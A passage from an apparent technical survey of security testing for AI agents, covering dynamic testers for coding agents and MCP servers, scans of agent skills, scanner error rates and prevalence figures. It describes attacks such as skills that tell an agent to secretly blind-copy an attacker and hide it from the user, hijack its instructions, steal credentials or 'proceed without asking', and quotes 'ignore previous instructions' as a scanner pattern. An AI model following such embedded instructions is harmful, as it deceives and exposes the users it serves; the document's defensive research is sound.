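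One of the 12 is in the coding assistant Aider. In the test, a file planted in a software project listed an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching the page, but it didn't check where the address led. A user who trusted the project would probably have agreed.

AgentLens found eight flaws in Aider. The static scanner Agent Audit found three, and AgentFuzz, whose 30 opening requests never reached a sink, found none. AgentLens also found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. When Lv and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside AgentLens, on its own, it found at most two of those in any of three attempts. A current model would probably do better alone, so the advantage of adding the rest of AgentLens may already be smaller.

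People can still disagree about whether a confirmed effect is a flaw. Two of the 12 CVEs concern agents that wrote unsafe database code because they followed a coding standard, supplied by the attacker, that called for it. The test confirms that this happens, but someone still has to decide how far a coding agent should trust the instructions in a project.

A dynamic test also finds only the effects it checks for. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a separate tester for flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources. The tester found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 widely used agents.

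### Which methods suit the long tail

In a random sample of 500 servers, VIPER-MCP took an average of 926 seconds per server, including 83 for the static phase and 813 for the dynamic phase. At that rate, testing all 39,884 repositories would take about 428 machine-days, or less than nine days on 50 machines. The model calls would cost extra.

A team could reduce this machine time by starting only the servers that have static alerts. The static phase would take about 38 machine-days for the whole collection. If 18% of the servers had alerts, as in Ananto and colleagues' comparison, the dynamic phase would add about 66 machine-days, bringing the total to about 104.

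The same calculation for the other systems gives much larger totals:

| System | Tested on | Average time per application | Time for 39,884 at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER-MCP | 500 MCP servers | 15 minutes | 428 machine-days |
| AgentLens | 5 coding agents | 40 minutes | 1,106 machine-days |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 popular agents | 3.4 hours | 5,650 machine-days |
| AgentFuzz | 20 popular agents | 3.45 CPU hours | 5,730 CPU-days |

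The last three would need less machine time than these totals for small programs. AgentFuzz's 69 CPU hours average five minutes per sink, so a server with two sinks might take only ten minutes.

Manual work is the bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues instrumented each agent by hand and specified where AgentFuzz should send its requests. At one hour per application, this would take about 20 person-years for 39,884 applications. VIPER-MCP automates its setup, which makes it the most suitable of the four for the long tail. The other three make more sense for a few large agents with many users, where a day of preparation could protect thousands of people.

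Some servers won't start because they depend on an outside service or an account that the tester doesn't have. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing such services with simple imitations that return plausible answers. A model could probably write many of these imitations, but tests that use them might miss flaws that depend on the real service's behaviour.

Chains of tools are harder to test because a user can connect several servers to the same agent. The 39,884 repositories form about 795 million pairs, so nobody can test every combination. An employer can test the combinations its staff use, and the company behind a host can test the most common ones.

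### Testing servers that belong to someone else

Researchers can run a private copy of an application if its code is public, but many remote servers don't offer that option. *Exposed by Design* therefore tested live servers directly. It confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. The others rejected the test messages, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. After a manual review of the stronger findings, the study reported 68 flaws to maintainers. At the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo.

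The study also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting a program limited access to an account. A server without OAuth can still require an access key or another kind of token. In the one round that counted servers offering tools without any credential, fewer than a quarter did so.

Across all 640 servers, the study counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run shell commands without a login. The count is approximate because it is based on the tools' names and descriptions. Running shell commands may be an intended feature when the tool is on a user's own computer, but on a public server with no login, it lets any stranger run them.

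An outside tester can't add hooks to someone else's server and has to infer what happened from its replies. In one case, the study sent a database query designed to match every record and got a much larger reply than usual, which is good evidence of SQL injection. In another, it asked a server to fetch an internal cloud address that can hand out credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, which it shouldn't have done. It doesn't support the study's further conclusion that the credentials were within reach, because such an address normally answers in milliseconds and a long delay is more typical of a failed connection.

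As precautions, the study limited simultaneous connections, left out tests that could overload a server, kept none of the data it received and gave maintainers at least 90 days before publication. It reports testing only servers that required no authentication, although by its own count 34 of the 414 had OAuth. It doesn't mention asking any operator for permission.

These precautions can't remove all of the risk to other people's systems. A database condition that matches every record does no damage to the data in a command that reads, but it could wipe a table in a command that deletes. The tester can't see the code and may not know which command the tool runs. Even if the tester throws away the reply, the server has already sent private records to a stranger.

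The law also limits this kind of testing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and the absence of a login doesn't necessarily mean permission. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a civil lawsuit or a prosecution in another country, and the tester, the server's operator and its hosting company may each be in a different country.

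The safest approach is to test a private copy wherever the code is available, as Liu and colleagues did. For a closed server, a team can ask the operator for written permission that names the server, the dates and the kinds of test. Without permission, the team should request only the opening message and the list of tools, as any ordinary client would. With these, the team can tell the operator that a shell tool is open to the public without running a command to prove it.

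## Scanning skills written in plain language

A skill can harm its user without containing any code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions told the agent to blind-copy an attacker's address without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. A taint scanner has no data flow to trace in those instructions, because no data moves until an agent reads them and sends an email.

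Code scanners can still find some problems in skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The tools found between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills, but none of the prompt injections.

The effect of a sentence in a skill, like that of a flaw in an MCP server, depends on the agent. One agent may follow the email skill's instructions, while another may refuse, ask the user first or have no access to email. Installing a skill lets its author influence how the agent uses its existing privileges but, as Pandey and colleagues explain, adds no new ones.

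### Reviewing a skill by hand

The following skill is invented and harmless:

```
---
name: meeting-minutes
description: Turns a meeting transcript into short minutes.
allowed-tools: Read Write
---
1. Ask the user which transcript to use.
2. Run scripts/tidy.py on it to remove the timestamps.
3. List each decision and who will carry it out.
4. Download the layout from https://example.com/layout.md
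   and follow it.
5. Save the result as minutes.md beside the transcript.
```

The script, `tidy.py`, opens the transcript, deletes the timestamps and writes a new file. A reviewer would ask four questions about this skill:

1. *What is it supposed to do?* It should turn one transcript into one set of minutes. It therefore has no reason to open the user's email or passwords.
2. *What does it tell the agent to do?* Most of the steps fit the description. The reviewer should also look for hidden comments, invisible characters and any instruction to keep something from the user. This skill has none.
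3. *What do its scripts do?* The only script reads and writes local files. Reviewers should also read scripts that the instructions never mention. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration, although no skill file refers to it.
4. *What does it fetch from elsewhere?* Step 4 is the weak point. The agent will follow whatever the downloaded file contains, and the owner of that address can change the file after the review. The author could remove this risk by putting the layout in the skill's folder.

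In at least one major agent, the `allowed-tools` line only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it lists. The skill can still use other tools, though readers can easily mistake the line for a limit. Here the list omits the shell that runs `tidy.py`, so such an agent would normally ask before running the script.

The fourth question is especially useful against malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The skill's own folder can then look almost clean. But most of these skills came from a few large campaigns, so the next attacker may use a different method.

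### The scan of 31,132 skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that pace, one person would take four to eight years to read the 31,132 skills in the study, so the team built an automated pipeline:

1. *Collection.* In December 2025 the team downloaded 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.
2. *Filtering.* It removed exact duplicates, skills in languages other than English, and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions. It also had to drop 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed. This left 31,132.
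3. *Static rules.* A scanner searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious text, such as code that sends data to an outside address or the phrase "ignore previous instructions".
4. *Language filters.* LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, looked for injected prompts, invisible characters and disguised text. Together, the rules and filters picked out 12,847 candidates.
5. *Model-based classification.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each candidate in full and gave a verdict with a confidence score. A score of 0.6 was enough to confirm a finding, but the model needed 0.8 to overrule a static rule.

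The pipeline flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. The unequal thresholds mean that it tends to keep a doubtful finding.

To validate the results, two researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand, without seeing the pipeline's output. The pipeline caught 52 of the 63 they judged vulnerable and wrongly flagged eight of the 137 harmless ones. The researchers initially disagreed about 34 of the 200, mostly because the same code could be either a normal feature or an attack.

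The study looked for 14 patterns and gave each a fixed severity. It counted each skill under its most severe pattern:

| Severity | Skills | Share | Examples of patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, collecting stored keys, disguised code |
| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% | Sending data to an outside address, running commands as administrator |
| Low | 3,985 | 12.8% | Requesting unnecessary permissions, libraries without a fixed version |

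The pipeline flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without, so the rate was about 1.7 times as high. The paper's figure of "2.12× more likely" is an odds ratio misstated as a ratio of rates. But only 11.5% of the skills had scripts, so by these figures about four in five flagged skills had no scripts. A team that checked only skills with scripts would miss most of the findings.

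### What a pattern proves

A pattern shows that a skill contains a certain kind of text or code, but not that an agent will act on it or that the author meant harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore advise treating the 26.1% as "patterns warranting review".

Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. One such pattern is a library without a fixed version, which lets a compromised update reach the skill automatically. This weakness is very common. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared an outside dependency left at least one without a fixed version.

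The study describes its high-severity patterns as strongly suggesting malicious intent, but one of its examples is an installation command for act, an open-source developer tool. The command downloads the project's own installation script and runs it with administrator rights. This is risky because the script could change, but many legitimate projects recommend installing software this way.

Some skills are also supposed to do dangerous things. In a smaller sample sorted by purpose, the pipeline flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills. The researchers read 60 of the flagged skills and found that about two thirds behaved like legitimate tools whose dangerous abilities were intended.

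The researchers read the 87 skills that looked most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in 23. They also report running 25 skills from their most confident high-severity findings, though this contradicts the paper's ethics statement, which says that nobody ran any potentially malicious skill. Of the 25, 18 did the harm that the scan had predicted, four were inconclusive and three were false alarms. These skills were chosen because the evidence against them was strong, so their 72% confirmation rate can't be applied to all 8,126.

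The absence of a suspicious pattern is also weak evidence that a skill is safe. The pipeline missed some skills that described harmful actions in innocent words and others whose code ran only under certain conditions. It found prompt injection in just 0.7% of skills, which may mean that such attacks were rare or that the pipeline was poor at detecting them. Malicious skills were also probably more common among the 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared.

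### Running the suspicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, went back to the two marketplaces in January 2026, when 98,380 skills were listed. They used static rules, with GPT-5.2 to judge the written instructions, to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, and then ran them.

The team ran each candidate several times in an isolated container, with a limit of 60 seconds. The container held fake passwords and keys, and monitoring software recorded network connections and file access. 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers then independently compared each of these skills' behavior with its documentation and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

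That is 0.16% of the collection, or about one skill in 627. The figure is far below the earlier study's 5.2% because it includes only skills that showed harmful behavior and that both reviewers judged malicious.

The study describes two main kinds of attacker:

- *Data thieves* download and run outside code, usually to steal passwords and keys. They accounted for 110 skills.
- *Agent hijackers* override the agent's instructions to control what it does. They accounted for 16 skills.

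Another eight skills did both, far fewer than chance would predict. A scanner that is good at finding one kind may therefore miss most of the other.

The counts mostly reflect a single publisher, who was behind 85 of the 157 skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all of them shared 26 identical lines. Their text included a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, but the skills installed code from the attacker's server. A registry could easily find all 85 by searching for the shared lines.

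Other attacks were harder to spot. One was a copy of a legitimate 484-line PowerPoint skill with three lines added. The new lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script, which secretly uploaded the user's file. The change is obvious when the copy is compared with the original, but a reviewer who saw only the copy could easily mistake the backup for a normal feature.

The researchers recorded 632 flaws in the 157 skills, and 84.2% of them were in SKILL.md. Only a third of all the flaws were classed as harmful instructions to the agent, and many of the others were ordinary download commands written into the text. A simple rule can find these commands if the scanner doesn't skip SKILL.md as documentation.

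The total of 157 is a minimum, since the team didn't run the other 94,093 skills and a one-minute test can miss delayed attacks. The true number is unclear. The researchers read a sample of 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and classed 93.2% as malware waiting for a trigger. The same rate across all 4,130 would mean about 3,850 more malicious skills. But the paper also reports that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed in the manual review were benign, which is hard to reconcile with such a high rate.

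Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of the 6,309 skills in their study, so they did not have to choose which ones to run. One model read each skill's files, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the skill, and in most cases another model judged the record of the run. Of the 336 skills flagged as threats, 292 were flagged only by reading, 33 only by running, and just 11 by both.

These flags are unconfirmed, and some of the researchers work for the company that operates the scanner. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published attack tools, so the capabilities that were flagged may be intended. Still, the small overlap is easy to understand, because half of the skills contained evidence that they could use a shell, but only about one in twelve did so in its test run. A single session exercises a small part of what a skill can do, so a test run with no suspicious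 behavior shouldn't clear a skill whose written contents look dangerous.

### Comparing scanner designs

Scanners for skills differ mainly in the evidence they use, and each kind of evidence leaves something out:

| Design | Evidence | Harm it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware signatures | Matches with known malicious files | New malware, harmful instructions, programs the skill downloads later |
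| Rules | Suspicious words and code | Unfamiliar wording, a description that contradicts the instructions |
| A model's judgement | The meaning of the text and code | Well-disguised code, content on outside servers |
| Repository context | The project around the skill | An attack hidden in a project that seems to explain it |
| Documentation check | Differences between the documentation and the code | Harm that the documentation presents as a normal feature |
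| Test run | Effects during a session | Delayed attacks, or attacks that need a particular user or input |

Signatures and rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but neither can detect a deceptive skill description. Badhe and Tiwari tested rules and a model on malicious skills they had made. Rules alone let in 52.9% of the skills and a model alone let in 42.9%, but the two together let in only 7.9%. The combination probably helped so much because half of the attack types involved signatures, altered files or old versions, which a model can't check by reading the text. But the combined check also rejected one harmless skill in five.

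A model that scans skills is exposed to the attacks it is looking for, because a malicious skill can contain instructions aimed at the model. Its verdict therefore shouldn't override a clear warning from a rule-based check unless a person reviews the case.

Repository context can help identify false alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) collected 238,180 skills and, for high-risk alerts, checked whether the flagged behavior fit the surrounding project. For example, reading cloud credentials makes sense in a project that manages cloud servers, but not in one that formats recipes. An attacker could defeat this check by adding a malicious skill to a copy of a suitable project.

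*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a skill's documentation with its code. The system first screens the skill for malicious code and dangerous dependencies. It then lists the capabilities described in the documentation and, separately, those found in the code. Each entry names a resource and a type of access, such as reading a file or sending data over the network. The two lists can match, only one can include items missing from the other, or each can include items the other lacks.

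Suppose `tidy.py` also uploaded the transcript. The code's list would then include a network capability missing from the documentation, and SkillProbe should report it as a hidden function. This check is useful because 115 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied did something that their documentation didn't reveal.

Comparing a skill's documentation with its code can reveal much less when the skill has no scripts, as was the case for 88.5% of those in the December 2025 collection. The instructions are then both the documentation and the program. If they openly tell the agent to send a file to an "analytics" service, there is no separate code to compare them with.

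Guo, Chen and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved about 70% of them, 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones, and marked the remaining 30.4% for further attention. The paper's figure of over 90% failing counts every skill with even a minor finding as a failure.

Those verdicts depend partly on the model inside SkillProbe. On the same 20 popular skills, the share approved ranged from 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% with two other models. The evaluation had no set of skills already known to be safe or malicious, so it doesn't show which model's verdicts were correct.

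### Skills that cause harm together

Most of these designs examine one skill at a time, but *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that unmodified skills that each pass a security check can cause harm when an agent uses them together. For example, one useful and legitimate skill might read passwords to set up a server, and another might post project notes to a public website. An agent that used both in one task might put a password in the notes.

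Better scanning of individual skills can't fully solve this. In a test that *LatentTriad* (2026) adapted from an earlier benchmark, the harmful and harmless cases contain identical skill documents. The cases differ in other material, such as the task and the workspace files, so a scanner that reads only the skills can't tell them apart.

Testing every combination is as impractical for skills as for MCP servers, so SkillProbe's final stage predicts which pairs could be dangerous. It labels each skill with the risky things the skill can produce and the risky things it can do with input. It then uses nine rules to identify dangerous pairs, such as a skill that outputs passwords and one that sends data to the internet.

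SkillProbe found 499 skills with at least one of these risks and drew 75,373 links between them. Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that the danger extends across the whole high-risk group. However, they linked any two skills that shared a type of risk, even if neither could pass data to the other. The number of links equals 61% of the possible pairs, which suggests that the labels are very broad. The links are predicted from labels, and the study didn't run the linked skills together to check for harm.

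A shorter list is more useful for manual review. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read credentials and send data over the network, so each might be able to steal credentials on its own. One person could read all 397 in about five weeks, taking half an hour for each.

*LatentTriad* tested ChainGuard, which checks for harmful combinations of separate skills by comparing each new skill with those the user has already installed. A user with 20 skills would need 20 comparisons to add another, and checking pairs could still miss harm that requires three skills.

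## Measuring how reliable the scanners are

Before acting on a scanner's alerts, a registry or employer needs to know how often those alerts are right and how much the scanner misses. Both are hard to measure for agent skills. Scanners often disagree about the same skill, and a scanner's measured error rates can change completely from one test to another.

### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub runs three scanners. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static scanner searches the text and code for patterns such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge whether the instructions give an agent risky powers.

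*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three scanners for 67,453 skill versions as of 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of them, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

The 0.69% overlap among the three scanners is low partly because two of them flagged few skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static scanner 6.6%, so the overlap could not have exceeded 6.6%. If each had flagged skills at random at its own rate, all three would have flagged about 0.25% of skills. The actual overlap is nearly three times that, though still small.

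The scanners also look for different things. ClawHub feeds their results and other information, such as a skill's origin, into an automated review that rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills rated suspicious but only 14 of the 206 rated malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious ones. This fits their purposes, since antivirus engines detect known malware in bundled files and SkillSpector looks for excessive or poorly explained powers.

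Two scanners can therefore disagree about a skill and both be right. One skill copies the user's meeting notes to local files through the user's logged-in desktop session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the review rated it clean because it openly describes what it does. A user may want to know about this intended power, but a registry has no reason to remove the skill.

These ratings can't show which scanner is more accurate, because a language model produced them after seeing the scanners' results. A skill may be rated malicious partly because VirusTotal flagged it. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, warn against treating the ratings as established facts.

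A scanner's reliability also depends on what its model is prompted to look for. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) tested open-source scanners on instructions that reduce human oversight, such as "proceed without asking". The scanners' precision was below 40%, but the same underlying model reached 71% when asked directly about oversight.

### A human audit of ClawHub's scanners

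People have to read the skills to find out which alerts are right. Xiong and Zhang did this for ClawHub's static scanner, VirusTotal and a language-model scanner. On 22 June 2026, the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings for which all of them had a clear result.

Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money. A powerful capability alone was not enough. They flagged 69 of the 180, but a flagged skill is not necessarily malicious.

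The 180 listings came from a pool of only 276. Xiong and Zhang wanted to judge the exact version on the registry, but their only copy of the skill files dated from 20 March. A listing qualified only if its latest version was in that copy and every file matched. Fewer than one in 200 listings met both conditions.

The pool therefore contains no skill published or updated after 20 March, although skills published after that date made up more than half of the registry by June. An attack campaign that began in April would be missing. The scanners had flagged 44% of the pool, compared with 39% of the 61,990 listings, but that similarity doesn't make the pool representative.

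The reviewers read 80 of the 122 flagged skills in the pool and 100 of the 154 unflagged ones. Xiong and Zhang then weighted each result by the number of skills it represented. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 61.1% (53–70%) | 18.7% (13–24%) | 67.4% (56–78%) |
| Static | 21.7% (17–27%) | 4.6% (1–8%) | 74.8% (57–92%) |
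| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19–31%) | 15.5% (12–19%) | 50.7% (39–63%) |

VirusTotal's low sensitivity is partly a result of the test, because the reviewers were looking for a much wider range of problems than malware.

About 37 of the 154 skills that no scanner had flagged (24.16%) still deserved review. The published rates imply that about 107 skills in the pool deserved review, so the three scanners together caught roughly 65% of them. The language-model scanner alone caught 61%. Adding the other two would have caught four or five more and raised about 20 more false alarms.

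The audit's pool was not a random sample of the registry, so the 24.16% can't be extrapolated to all 37,842 listings that no scanner had flagged. Doing so would give an unsupported estimate of more than 9,000 skills in need of review.

### Tests on unfamiliar sources

Collections of skills with known labels allow larger tests, and scanners can score well on them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced such a collection and tested a scanner on it with several language models. With the best models, the scanner scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a lenient version of F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and precision.

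A scanner's high score on one collection of skills may not carry over to another. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public sources, including the similarly named MalSkillBench. Removing duplicates and 34 texts that had been labelled both malicious and harmless left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 harmless ones.

They then trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious skills from their wording. When they split the skills at random between training and testing, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. They repeated the test with three whole sources kept out of training, and the classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones (62.4%).

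The classifier's overall score fell from 0.932 to 0.665 when whole sources were held out, but only to 0.916 when similar malicious skills were kept on the same side of the train-test split, so near-copies shared between training and test data explain little of the drop. The classifier had probably learned the writing habits of particular sources and treated unfamiliar harmless skills as malicious. A registry would have the same problem whenever new authors arrived.

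Wang and colleagues also tried three ready-made scanners on the skills from the held-out sources:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.55% |

In this test, SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so an alert was evidence that a skill was harmless.

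The scanners received only each skill's main instructions, so they could not detect malware in the skills' scripts. One source supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, and most of the malicious ones came from a collection in which researchers had inserted the attacks. The test is good evidence that the scanners' error rates vary between sources, but weaker evidence of what those rates would be on a real registry.

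### How settings change the result

Cisco's scanner did far better at finding malicious skills in another test. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner caught 73 of the malicious ones (91%) but flagged 33 of the harmless ones (55%).

The main difference may be the threshold for an alert. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner reported anything, while Wang and colleagues required a finding of high or critical severity. The tests also used different skills, and the scanner could examine whole skills in one but only the instructions in the other. The two results can't show how much each difference mattered.

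Alert counts don't reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, the median was one alert for both. YARA, a general tool that matches files against malware signatures, averaged 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

Adding a language model didn't help here either. With Qwen3 8B, a small model, Cisco's scanner caught fewer malicious skills and wrongly flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. A stronger model might do better.

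The alert threshold used to measure false positives should match the action that follows an alert. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless files. One scanner flagged 50.4% of them and another flagged 17.4%. The study also calculated a separate false positive rate for alerts serious enough to block a skill. A registry that blocks skills automatically needs the rate for blocking alerts, while one that sends every alert to a reviewer needs the rate for all alerts.

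A team should also choose its threshold before looking at the final test results. One scanner in the *SkillGate* study wrongly flagged only 0.73% of the files, but its threshold was chosen with the right answers already known, which isn't possible for new skills. Truong-Le and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on 560 skills and testing on 140 others.

### False alarms in a registry of 100,000 skills

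Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 1,000 of them malicious. A scanner with the word classifier's error rates would find 956 of the 1,000. It would also flag 62.4% of the 99,000 harmless skills, which is about 61,800 false alarms. Only one alert in 66 would be right. At half an hour per alert, checking them all would take one person nearly 16 years of full-time work.

With the error rates Wang and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner, the registry would get about 1,090 false alarms. One person could check all the alerts in a little over three months, but the alerts would include only 25 of the 1,000 malicious skills. The other 975 would remain on the registry.

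| Error rates from | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word classifier | 956 | 61,776 | 1.5% |
| SkillFortify | 253 | 49,401 | 0.5% |
| Cisco's scanner, serious alerts only | 25 | 1,089 | 2.2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' own system | 850 | 8,250 | 9.3% |

For comparison, 1% of skills picked at random would be malicious.

The last row shows why a published precision can mislead. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that runs each skill in a sandbox and uses a language model to assess the evidence. Its precision was 93%, but more than half of the skills in the test were malicious. If only 1% had been malicious, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 9%. This estimate is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from five mistakes among 60 harmless skills. The true rate could be between about 3%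 and 18%, or 2,700 to 18,200 false alarms.

A short formula gives the same results for any share of malicious skills:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

If 1% of skills are malicious, the odds that a given skill is malicious are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the scanner's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. For the word classifier, that is 95.6 ÷ 62.4, or about 1.5, so its alerts give a reviewer very little information. For half of all alerts to be right, the multiplier would have to be 99. A scanner with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% to reach that.

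### What the surrounding project adds

Checking flagged skills against the software projects around them, as *Context Matters* did, can reduce the number of alerts people have to read. The study began with 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based analysis had flagged as serious. It drew 3,000 at random and could download the project for 2,887 of them.

A language model then read part of each skill, along with the project's introduction and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill matched the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

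That figure is a share of the cases that two scanners had already flagged, not the share of all skills that are malicious. The 15 also include only cases where the skill matched its project but the project looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. On another measure in the study, 121 cases scored low because the skill had little connection to its project or the project was immature. At least 106 of those were not among the 15, although a skill that doesn't fit its project might be one that an attacker added.

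Two reviewers manually checked only 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. That result would still be plausible if as many as 15% of the flagged projects were harmful. The study had no set of known malicious projects, so it couldn't measure how often the manual check would clear one by mistake.

The check costs only about one cent per case, so running it on the 61,800 false alarms in the example would cost roughly $600. Because its sensitivity is unknown, using it to decide which alerts to read first is safer than using it to dismiss them. It also can't cover skills with no public project around them, so the study had to leave out those from ClawHub.

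Judging whole projects by their skills can create the opposite problem, because a project with many skills has more chances to be flagged. On the marketplace Skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of projects contained a flagged skill. If each skill independently had a 19.3% chance of being flagged, a project with five skills would have a 66% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

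### Why prevalence figures differ a hundredfold

Published estimates of how many agent applications are dangerous range from about a quarter to less than one in 500. The following figures are all correct counts of something, but they count different things:

| Finding | Share | Examined | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one risky pattern | 26.1% | 31,132 skills | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
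| A critical security flag | 13.4% | 3,984 skills | Snyk, cited in *Context Matters* |
| A malicious rating from an automated review | 0.3% | 67,453 skills | Koc and colleagues |
| Confirmed malice | 0.16% | 98,380 skills | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Confirmed exploits (previously unknown flaws) | 0.27% | 39,884 MCP server repositories | Sun and colleagues |

Scanner error explains little of the highest figure, 26.1%. When Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their pipeline with human labels, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its false positive rate was 5.8%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the difference between the two rates gives an estimate of the true share, (26.1 − 5.8) ÷ (82.5 − 5.8), or about 26%. The estimate is close to the flagged share because the missed skills and false alarms almost cancel out.

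Most of the gap comes from the definition, because the 26.1% also includes careless code and minor risks such as a library whose version isn't pinned.

Confirmation then removes most of the remaining candidates. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the best method using only static scanning had a precision of at most 1.1% for confirmed malicious skills. Such a method flags at least 90 skills for each one confirmed, enough to produce a nearly hundredfold gap.

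The 0.27% from Sun and colleagues is close to the malware figure only by coincidence, because it counts careless flaws in servers.

Attack campaigns can also change the figures quickly. Koc and colleagues cite an early audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. By April, *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed only 0.95% of skills on the same registry as malicious. The methods differed, but the registry had also grown and removed many malicious skills. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub.

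A single publisher can have a similar effect. One was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and without those 85 the share would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but it counted republished copies separately and left some flagged skills unchecked for lack of time. The count is therefore not the number of different attacks or the total number of malicious skills.

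The right figure depends on the decision. A team planning how many reviewers to hire needs to know what share of skills its own scanner flags. A team estimating how many malicious skills users might install should start from confirmed cases and allow for those that testing missed.

### What a scanner report should state

A reader can't judge a scanner from a single accuracy score. A report should give at least:

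- *The target.* Does a flag mean deliberate malice, a careless flaw or a powerful feature that someone should review?
- *The setup.* This includes the version, the language model and its instructions, the files examined and the threshold for an alert. The report should also say whether the team chose the threshold before seeing the test results.
- *The test items.* Readers need to know where they came from, when the team collected them, and whether any came from sources used to develop the scanner.
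- *The correct answers.* Who or what decided which items were bad, and did they see the scanner's results first?
- *The four counts.* These are the bad items flagged and missed, and the harmless items flagged and passed. They let readers calculate the error rates and the uncertainty themselves.
- *The items without a result.* A failed scan should not count as a pass.
- *The expected workload.* The report should estimate how many alerts the scanner would produce on the real registry and how many would be right, for a stated share of bad items.

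For malicious skills, the report should also include the number of separate campaigns the test covers. A rule that recognised only the largest publisher's shared lines would detect 54% of Liu, Chen and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, but none from other attackers.

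## Reporting flaws and getting them repaired

A confirmed flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs the code and users install the repair. Reviewers usually report flaws caused by carelessness through coordinated disclosure, which works only if a maintainer exists and responds. They report malicious applications to the registry instead.

### From a confirmed finding to a fix

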